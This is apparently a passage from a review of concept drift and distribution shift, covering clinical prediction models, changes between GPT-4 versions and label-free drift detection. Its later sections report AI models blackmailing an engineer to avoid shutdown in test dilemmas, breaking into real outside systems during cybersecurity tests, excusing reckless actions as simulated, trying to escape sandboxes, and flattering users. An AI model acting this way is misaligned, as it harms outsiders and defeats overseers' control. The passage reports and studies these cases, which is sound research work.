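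According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis model, but the pooled result from outside studies was 0.65. The model often did worse than Epic had reported, but these figures do not show that it got worse over time. The Michigan study covered less than a year and had no earlier results from the same hospital for comparison. It also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which had relied on billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called these codes imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Results also varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction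 Model of Sepsis*.

The claim that a deployed sepsis model degraded comes from the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses said there were too many.

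Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, made this a standard example of distribution shift. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision. They blame both a change in the patients' demographic characteristics, which would be a change in P(X), and a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. The second explanation is plausible, because many fevers now came from a virus. But their letter gives no accuracy figures, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy either.

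They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of patients triggering alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the absence of healthier patients alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase must come from additional patients with high scores, some of whom may have been as ill as their scores suggested. The episode therefore shows that inputs and workload changed a lot, but concept drift remains a reasonable guess.

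Michigan later resumed using the original model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied Michigan and three other health systems, all of which used the original model for alerts until they replaced it with a second version. Epic released the second version, a different type of model, in 2022, and each health system adjusted it to its own past patients before use. Over 227,091 hospital visits, the second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites. The original, which ran on the same patients without sending alerts, scored from 0.65 to 0.84.

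This comparison shows that the new model is better, but not that the old one had decayed. The old model's results cannot be compared with the 0.63 from 2019 either, since the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new model's figures may also be somewhat too high, because its alerts could prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers think this effect was small because the sepsis rate did not change after the switch.

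Large differences between sites remain. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version and 95 were using the new one.

### Ageing in simulated deployments

The widely quoted figure that 91% of machine learning models degrade with time comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined each of four common types of model with 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, flight delays at 15 airports, waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the prices of 11 stocks. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided the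 later average squared error by the error at the time of training. After thousands of these runs, they found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

Error grew slowly in some cases, and in others it stayed low for a year and then rose sharply. Sometimes the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors became much larger, which an average would hide. Some errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, which was stronger when the model was trained on only three months of data instead of a full year. Season was a hidden context in those cases, so the pattern fits recurring drift.

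Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from drift, because a neural network broke down on a dataset where a simpler model remained accurate. That result shows that some models are more fragile than others. But a fixed model's expected error stays the same as long as the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes does, so a lasting rise in error means that the distribution has changed. The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the predicted quantity, but the remaining datasets could still have contained slow changes or changes in P(Y|X). Their experiment did not separate covariate shift from concept drift.

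The 91% is also a poor estimate of the share of deployed models that degrade. No organisation was relying on these models, and the researchers chose the datasets for their completeness, not to represent any industry. They do not state how much the error had to rise to count as degradation. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against reading the number as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade.

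### Systems followed in use

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems that a large healthcare organisation used on real patients for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds in that time. The table compares their results before deployment, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

| System | AUROC before | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before | First six months | Later |
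|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Calibration got worse in all four systems. AUROC clearly fell in three, while the fall for the diagnostic system was within the margin of error. In the first two systems, the calibration slope dropped noticeably within six months but AUROC barely moved, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

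Kopanitsa also recorded how often inputs were missing and how late they arrived. These measures tracked the decline in calibration much better than changes in the patients' age, sex or illnesses did. The missing inputs were mainly recent ones, such as new vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the model ran. This suggests that a deteriorating data feed caused much of the decline. The decline could also involve concept drift. If a blank field used to mean that a doctor saw no need for a test and now means that the laboratory is slow, the same record indicates a different risk.

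The study has one author, covers one anonymous organisation, and found associations, which do not prove a cause. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* instead attributes one decline to changes in patient characteristics. In the study it cites, which covered four models and 1.83 million records, performance fell gradually over two and a half years.

A broken feed can also stop a model completely. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Weekly runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, somebody had changed the text description attached to a type of brain scan, and the software that sends scans to the algorithms no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the hospital's technical systems had cut off a program that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Staff repaired the first connection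 and retired the prostate program because a substitute was already in use. Counting runs was enough to find both failures, neither of which involved drift in the relation between images and anatomy.

Some differences between development data and live data are present from the first day of use. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that a live model's inputs differed from the archived records used to develop it, even though the team had carefully matched the two sources. A drop in performance right after launch may therefore not be caused by change over time.

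### Older models tested on later patients

Many researchers test a model on stored records of later patients, without using it in care. Their studies often contain enough detail to suggest what kind of shift occurred.

The clearest evidence of concept drift comes from intensive care units in Silesia, Poland. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compared how patient characteristics related to death at different times between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for the other characteristics, 15 of 37 associations had changed significantly, compared with about two expected by chance at the 5% level. A model from the earlier years still ranked later patients as well as before, and its calibration slope stayed near 1. Its only problem was that it predicted too many deaths. The paper suggests that the individual changes partly cancelled out, and it calls the result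 "level drift", which a hospital can correct by re-estimating the baseline risk.

*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found a similar pattern. On newer data, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration slope of 0.99, but its calibration intercept was 0.28, which means the actual odds of the outcome were about a third higher than predicted. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25%. According to the paper, the likely explanation is that the outcome had become more common.

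Bayes' rule shows why that would produce this pattern. For an outcome that either happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), the odds given the inputs are

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same and only P(Y) changes, so everyone's odds change by the same factor. For a well-calibrated model, this moves the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1. AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on P(X|Y). The COPD results fit label shift well, though a change in treatment that altered everyone's odds equally would look the same.

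A fall in AUROC with little change in calibration is often due to covariate shift. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a health model's AUROC fell over successive years of follow-up from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men. The people at highest risk had probably already had the event and left the group, and those who remained were more alike and so harder to rank. The model's rule may have been as correct as before.

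*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in performance for a model that predicts death after surgery. The developers trained the model on inpatients and outpatients but tested it live on inpatients only. Most outpatients are at low risk, so leaving them out would make it harder to rank patients by risk even if nothing else had changed.

In other cases the cause is unknown. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 later patients whose characteristics did not differ significantly from those of the original group. The AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was only 0.58. Concept drift could explain this, since inputs and outcome rates were apparently unchanged, but the model may also have been overfitted from the start. An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme for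 any new patients. The same doubt applies to *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, in which AUROC fell from 0.72 in the original test to 0.66 among later cancer patients at the same centre.

Changes in how often a hospital orders tests can make a model's predictions much worse for some groups of patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death within two weeks. After one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots, AUROC was 0.12 lower for patients with respiratory diseases. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it was 0.26 lower after the change in the heart failure test. The size of these losses is uncertain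 because the reported margins account for differences between repeated training runs but not for the small number of patients in some groups. The inputs shifted, but the study did not establish whether the risk of death for a given set of inputs had also changed.

How fast a model degrades also depends on how its developers trained it. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared training methods by training models on one US health system's hospital records and testing them on Duke University's. A model trained on a single recent year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, while one that the researchers designed to withstand drift lost 2.6%. A third method lost only 1.8% in eight years, but its worst-case performance was the lowest to begin with, so a low rate of decay is not enough reason to choose a model.

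Even a moderate decline can be harmful over a longer period. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010.

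### Stable models and harmless shifts

Some models have kept their accuracy. For the first six months of 2024, London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model to predict whether children with heart disease would have a short or long stay. Doctors did not see the predictions, so the model could not influence the outcomes. Its average accuracy was 78%, in line with earlier tests, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. But six months is a short time. In the ward and sepsis systems that Kopanitsa followed, AUROC also barely changed in the first six months, and most of the fall came later.

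A Chinese study, *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, also reports stability. The researchers applied existing models to 22,079 patients discharged in 2024 and 2025 and obtained an AUROC of 0.81. However, the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.136, compared with 0.062 and 0.074 when the original two models were evaluated. A higher readmission rate among the later patients could explain the difference, because the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. Still, the AUROC alone does not justify the paper's conclusion that calibration remained good.

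Large changes in the input distribution, P(X), sometimes do no measurable harm. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. The arrival of COVID-19 changed the images enough to trigger a drift detector, but the average AUROC of a model that looked for 14 conditions stayed about the same. Averages can hide losses, however. When the researchers artificially changed the patient mix, results for individual conditions moved more than the averages did.

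A change that seems important may not alter the data much. Two of the Toronto hospitals in the study by Subasri and colleagues replaced their test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, and the researchers' detector found no shift. How often doctors ordered certain tests mattered more to the model than the switch to the new test.

### Gaps in the evidence

These studies cannot establish what share of deployed models degrade, because their models are not a random sample. Hospitals have little to publish when a model keeps working, while suppliers have little reason to disclose that theirs has failed. Researchers who propose a remedy for drift need datasets where ordinary models decline, but those presenting a new model benefit from showing that it is stable. Selection also occurs within studies. Kopanitsa excluded systems that their operators had retrained or adjusted, which leaves out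 any that had declined and been repaired.

Many failures probably go unrecorded. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way of monitoring it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes existing monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback and occasional audits. Official reports of harm are unlikely to supply the missing data, because *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals report few problems with medical devices. Even the Mayo Clinic's team, which Cook and colleagues say has existed since 2019, began monitoring in earnest only in 2024.

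The field studies described here all come from medicine, and their rates are a poor guide to lending, fraud detection or computer security. Fraudsters and attackers change their behaviour on purpose to avoid detection, which patients rarely do. Companies may also keep their records private. For example, *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a drift detector partly on proprietary data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, so outside researchers cannot check how much the underlying model had degraded.

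## Drift in general-purpose models and agents

Each hospital model predicted one thing, and its predictions could be checked against later records. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, answers questions, writes code and sorts complaints, often for operators who had no part in training it. No single outcome Y covers all these tasks, so it is not obvious what the "concept" in concept drift is.

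The definition of concept drift still works if we apply it to each task separately. The input X is everything the model receives for that task, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, and any documents or results from other programs. Y is the right answer or, where many answers would do, a judgement of whether a response is acceptable. Because the operator sets that standard, each task has its own concept, and one task can drift while another stays the same. Operators usually can't see the training distribution, so their practical baseline is the cases they tried the model on before adopting it.

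Accuracy on a task can fall because the joint distribution P(X,Y) changes, for example when facts change after the training cutoff or when the operator's users, documents or tools change. Accuracy can also fall even if the distribution stays the same, because a developer replaces the model but keeps its name, and the new model gives different answers.

### Facts, documents and tools that change

A language model's training data end on some date, and the facts in them become outdated. After an election, the same question, "Who is the prime minister?", may have a different correct answer. This is concept drift, and the date is the hidden context. Adding the date to the question removes the drift in the formal sense, but doesn't give the model the election result. The operator also has to supply the new fact, for instance by letting the model search the web.

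A model may misjudge the current date even when the date is stated. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave an example in September 2026 from a set of stress tests. The test environment gave the date as 1 August 2026, but a model's written reasoning treated 2025 as the present and took the 2026 dates on security certificates as a sign that the setting was fake. The setting was a simulation, but the same reasoning would have led to the same conclusion on the real internet in August 2026.

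A model's outdated knowledge is occasionally useful to researchers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran most of their experiments on how models behave in ethical dilemmas with two Claude models, chosen because their initial training came before Anthropic published the test. The models therefore could not have learned about the test from their training data.

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers and then cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks about returning shoes after 20 days should now get a different answer, which is concept drift. If the shop's software attaches the current returns policy to every question, the policy is part of the input X. The right answer for any given question and policy then stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes, which is covariate shift. But if someone forgets to replace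 the old policy document, the model will correctly apply the outdated 30-day rule.

A change of customers can also cause covariate shift. If the shop starts selling to businesses, the model will receive unfamiliar questions, but the old questions will still have the same correct answers. A change in a tool can cause concept drift. If the order database switches from writing the day first to writing the month first, "03/04" will mean 4 March instead of 3 April, so the same input will call for a different answer.

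### New versions under an old name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes between model versions. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. Since the questions and right answers were fixed, any difference had to come from the models. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

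| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answering opinion questions at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writing code that passes tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Multi-step questions answered by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

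The apparent collapse in coding came from a change of format. The June version put marks around its code to display it neatly in a chat window, and the automatic judge could not run code that contained them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. The new format would have been an improvement for a person reading the code in a chat window, but it would have caused failures for a company that fed the output straight into another program. Format also explains part of the gain on the Wikipedia questions, because the software around the model could not read some of the March version's correct answers.

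The result for prime numbers caused more argument. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, points out that the first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on primes. When the paper's critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test containing only primes, this change in the default guess looks like a severe loss of ability.

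Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites and still found the fall from 84% to 51%. Their critics had left out every composite with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 82% of which are multiples of 2, 3 or 5. A model that answered "prime" unless a number had one of those three factors would score about 91% on the revised test, but only 50% on an equal mix of primes and the critics' composites. Both findings would make sense if the March version could rule out easy composites and guessed at the rest.

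The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time in the revised test. It would therefore have scored almost 90% on whole numbers picked at random from the same range, since most of them are composite. A fixed model's score depends on the mix of cases, as it did for the lender, so even a comparison between versions holds only for the mix the testers chose.

The two sides also disagreed about what the March version was doing. One of its answers listed all the primes that might divide 19,997, then stated that none did. The critics called this a pretence of checking, while Chen and colleagues counted it as correct reasoning. In March, asking for step-by-step work raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, so writing out the steps helped, but this doesn't prove that the model carried out every division. The June version mostly skipped the steps and gave answers about four characters long.

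The critics' main point was that capability, which is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, differs from behaviour, which is what it does with a given prompt. They saw a change in behaviour and no evidence of lost capability. Zou also said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was hard to call the models better or worse in general. But the critics accepted that a change in behaviour can affect an operator in much the same way as lost capability, because a product built on one way of prompting may stop working.

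Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some disagreement between two tests is normal. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by running the same version twice. GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions differed in 2.8% of cases between two runs of the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance variation would explain. Average scores can hide such changes. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, including some from wrong to right.

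Later studies have found changes in conduct as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites Naser (2026), who traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. It criticises these studies, and the one by Chen and colleagues, for not stating the resolution of their measurements, meaning the smallest change they could have detected. This omission matters less for a reversal than for a small change or a finding of no change.

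Even developers can miss such changes. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT led it to flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire develops tools for examining the inside of models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

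A new model version and concept drift can look the same to an operator, because both produce worse answers to familiar questions, but they need different remedies. The shop would need to update its documents if its returns policy had changed, but rewrite its instructions or go back to the earlier version if the model had changed. An operator can tell the two apart by keeping a set of old inputs and sending them again. If the answers differ by more than the usual variation, the model or its settings have changed. Operators could identify a new version sooner if they could see a version number, so providing one is a useful form of transparency. Staying on a fixed version prevents changes to the model, but its knowledge still becomes outdated, and the developer may withdraw the version. AI as Normal Technology reported that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months in 2023.

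### Training that does not carry over

Operators also need to know how a model will act in situations that nobody has tested. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs, sending messages or using websites. In alignment training, developers use examples and rewards to try to teach a model to act as they intend.

Such training can fall behind the way people use a model. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of this training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat. But when researchers gave Claude 4 models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes misbehaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This resembles covariate shift, because blackmail was still wrong but the inputs were unlike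 those in the training. The models also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of runs across three kinds of dilemma. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. A dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice did as well with a twenty-eighth of the text.

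The advice data also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas brought no improvement. Its success depended not only on its topic but also on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate on the dilemmas was 19%.

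Training a model on cases that resemble a test can make the test less informative. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes the visible symptom but may leave the broader problem.

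*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Training examples do not determine what a model will do with inputs outside their range, which was also the problem with the employment model trained only on young people. An operator who knew everything about the final stage of training could therefore still misjudge how the model would act on inputs that stage did not cover.

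The evidence that good training carries over is encouraging but limited. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, and say their tests cannot rule out harmful conduct in other situations. Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. Writing for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some methods carry over.

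### Simulated and real settings

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' environment differed from the one described to them. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

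The concept of drift partly fits the incidents. Whether the target was real was a hidden context, at least in the instructions. The same instructions called for different actions depending on that context, because breaking into a simulated computer was the purpose of the exercise and breaking into a stranger's computer was an attack. Training may have contributed to the mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain.

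But as the models worked, they received considerable evidence that the systems were real. If X includes that evidence, the right action given X had not changed, and the models had failed on an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

"Drift" is also misleading if it suggests that the models' conduct was sound until the setting changed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently mistook real targets for simulated ones. In September, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points partway through the record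 and gave it clearer signs that the setting was real. Its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

Similar conduct had occurred in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes with rewards, the model acted recklessly, dishonestly or destructively towards mock websites and applications, and excused this in its written reasoning because the setting was simulated. The setting was in fact simulated, but Anthropic regards the excuse as a problem even when it is true. Part of the fault was therefore present before the model encountered the real internet, though Anthropic found no single root cause.

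Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 were too coarse to reveal how much one training decision mattered. The company had trained two versions and released the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The released version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Researchers later trained a version on a broader set of these exercises and measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. That version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out.

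Anthropic also simulated the incidents to compare its models. In a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Results varied widely with the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise, at 27%. But in coding tasks that no model could complete without crossing the boundary of its isolated environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic warns against reading a precise ranking into these figures, partly because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.

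The hacking exercise also cannot establish how often the models tested would cause harm in a real setting, because whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it correctly described the setting in its reasoning as at least partly fake. The lender that was moving to Southtown could first test its model on old loans from that town without risk to anyone, but developers have no equally safe way to observe how an agent treats real outsiders.

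## What can be detected before outcomes are known

Operators can find harmful drift by counting a model's errors, but only once they know the outcomes. Many outcomes arrive late and some never arrive, so operators often rely on label-free monitoring, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. This method can reveal a large covariate shift within a few hundred cases, but it cannot reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, however many cases the operator collects.

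### Late and missing outcomes

It usually takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a suspected fraud was real, once a customer has disputed the payment or investigators have finished their work. For consumer credit the delay is 12 to 36 months, and reports of suspected money laundering may take years to resolve. These estimates come from *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026).

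Such delays are expensive if the concept has drifted. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples receives 1,000 applications a month, half of them from type A, and learns nothing about a loan for 12 months. A slump then cuts type A's repayment rate from 90% to 40%. By the time the first results arrive, the lender has made 6,000 loans, of which 3,600 will fail instead of the expected 600.

Partial outcomes can reveal a problem before the full outcomes are known. A missed first payment, for example, gives a lender an early warning. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested this approach with a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days. Checking the ranking against the first five days of returns gave an earlier alarm than a running average of completed 20-day results. For failures that followed no unusual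 change in the inputs, the alarm came a median of 25 trading days earlier.

Some outcomes cost too much to collect. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, considered a hate speech filter on Twitter, which then carried about 500 million tweets a day. They estimated that paying people to judge 0.5% of those tweets to check the filter would cost $50,000 a day.

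A decision can also prevent anyone from learning the outcome. Suppose type B's repayment rate rises from 30% to 80%. The lender still refuses every type B applicant, and most of these refusals are now mistakes, so accuracy falls from 80% to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 55%. Approving everybody would be correct 85% of the time. But the lender has repayment records only for type A borrowers, 90% of whom still repay, so the records will never show the change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes a similar limit in its own method, which cannot detect a concept change that does not affect the monitored performance measure.

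To find out whether the repayment rate of type B applicants has changed, the lender would have to approve some of them at random. Out of 50 such loans, it would expect about 15 repayments at the old rate and 40 at the new one, a difference too large to miss. If the rate had not changed, about 35 of the 50 loans would default.

### Why unchanged inputs hide concept drift

The impossibility argument runs as follows:

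1. A label-free monitor calculates a number from a batch of recent inputs and the model's outputs. A fixed model's output depends only on its input, so the number depends only on the inputs.
2. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after a change, the number has the same distribution too.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold, so the chance of an alarm is also the same before and after. A monitor that raises false alarms for 5% of normal batches will raise an alarm for only 5% of drifted ones. An operator could do as well by ignoring the data and sounding an alarm at random one time in twenty.

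Confidence scores, disagreement between models and explanations of outputs add no information about outcomes beyond what the inputs contain, because software calculates all of them from the inputs. The same is true when models use random numbers, since those numbers carry no information about outcomes.

Suppose the lender examines 200 applications after each of the changes in the first worked example. With the original mix, it would expect 100 from type A, with a standard error of about 7. After the covariate shift, it would expect 40, which is about 8.5 standard errors lower (z = 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200)) and too large a gap to plausibly be due to chance. After the concept drift, it would still expect 100. The lender could therefore detect the covariate shift from the applications, but not the concept drift, even though the drift lowers accuracy by 25 points and the shift lowers it by only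 6.

Sanderink expresses the limit as a formula. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often a monitor raises an alarm when there is drift, and how often it raises none when there isn't. For any label-free monitor,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

Here δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a batch of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a single application under the covariate shift, δ is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, so no monitor can be right more than 65% of the time. For 200 applications, δ is almost 1, and a lender that raised an alarm whenever fewer than 70 of them came from type A would be wrong less than once in 10,000 batches. Under the concept drift, δ is 0 for a batch of any size, so no monitor can do better than chance, which is 50%.

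More unlabeled inputs do not help because two situations can have identical inputs but different correct answers. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for classifiers that return a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. They construct two such situations and show that a label-free method whose lists include the right answer often enough in both must return needlessly long lists in one of them, even with unlimited inputs.

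The argument applies only if the whole batch of inputs has the same distribution as before, not just each input taken separately. If stocks begin to rise and fall together, a monitor may detect this even though each stock looks normal on its own. The argument also covers only the information that the monitor uses. A lender could add part of the hidden context to its monitoring by tracking local factory closures. It could then notice a closure even if application forms looked the same as before, but it would still have to guess how much the closure had changed repayment.

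### How label-free methods work

Label-free methods look for a dependence between data and time. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) proved that, apart from technical exceptions, a stream of data drifts exactly when the data and their dates are statistically dependent, meaning that a record's date helps predict its contents. After the lender's covariate shift, a recent application is more likely than an older one to come from type B, so type and date are dependent. After the concept drift, type and date are independent, and the date would help the lender predict only the outcome. Hinder and colleagues use this form of dependence to define strict concept drift.

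This theorem allows engineers to use any existing test of independence as a drift detector. Hinder and colleagues built one called SWIDD, which attaches a date to each record and tests whether the records depend on their dates within a single stretch of time. This is useful for detecting cycles. If students apply for loans mostly in September, any two full years contain the same mix of applicants, so comparing the years won't reveal the cycle, but testing for dependence on the date can.

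Many other detectors compare an old sample with a new one. For a single variable such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of applicants below each income level in both samples and takes the largest gap between the two shares. If chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, the test indicates drift. To compare many variables at once, analysts can use the earth mover's distance, which treats each sample as a heap of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. They can also use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of records within each sample to the similarity of records across the two samples.

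These distances are slow to compute on large samples. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express save time by splitting the data into batches and averaging the distances between them. They state that without outcomes they can detect a change in P(Y|X) only if P(X) also changes.

Another problem is that large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

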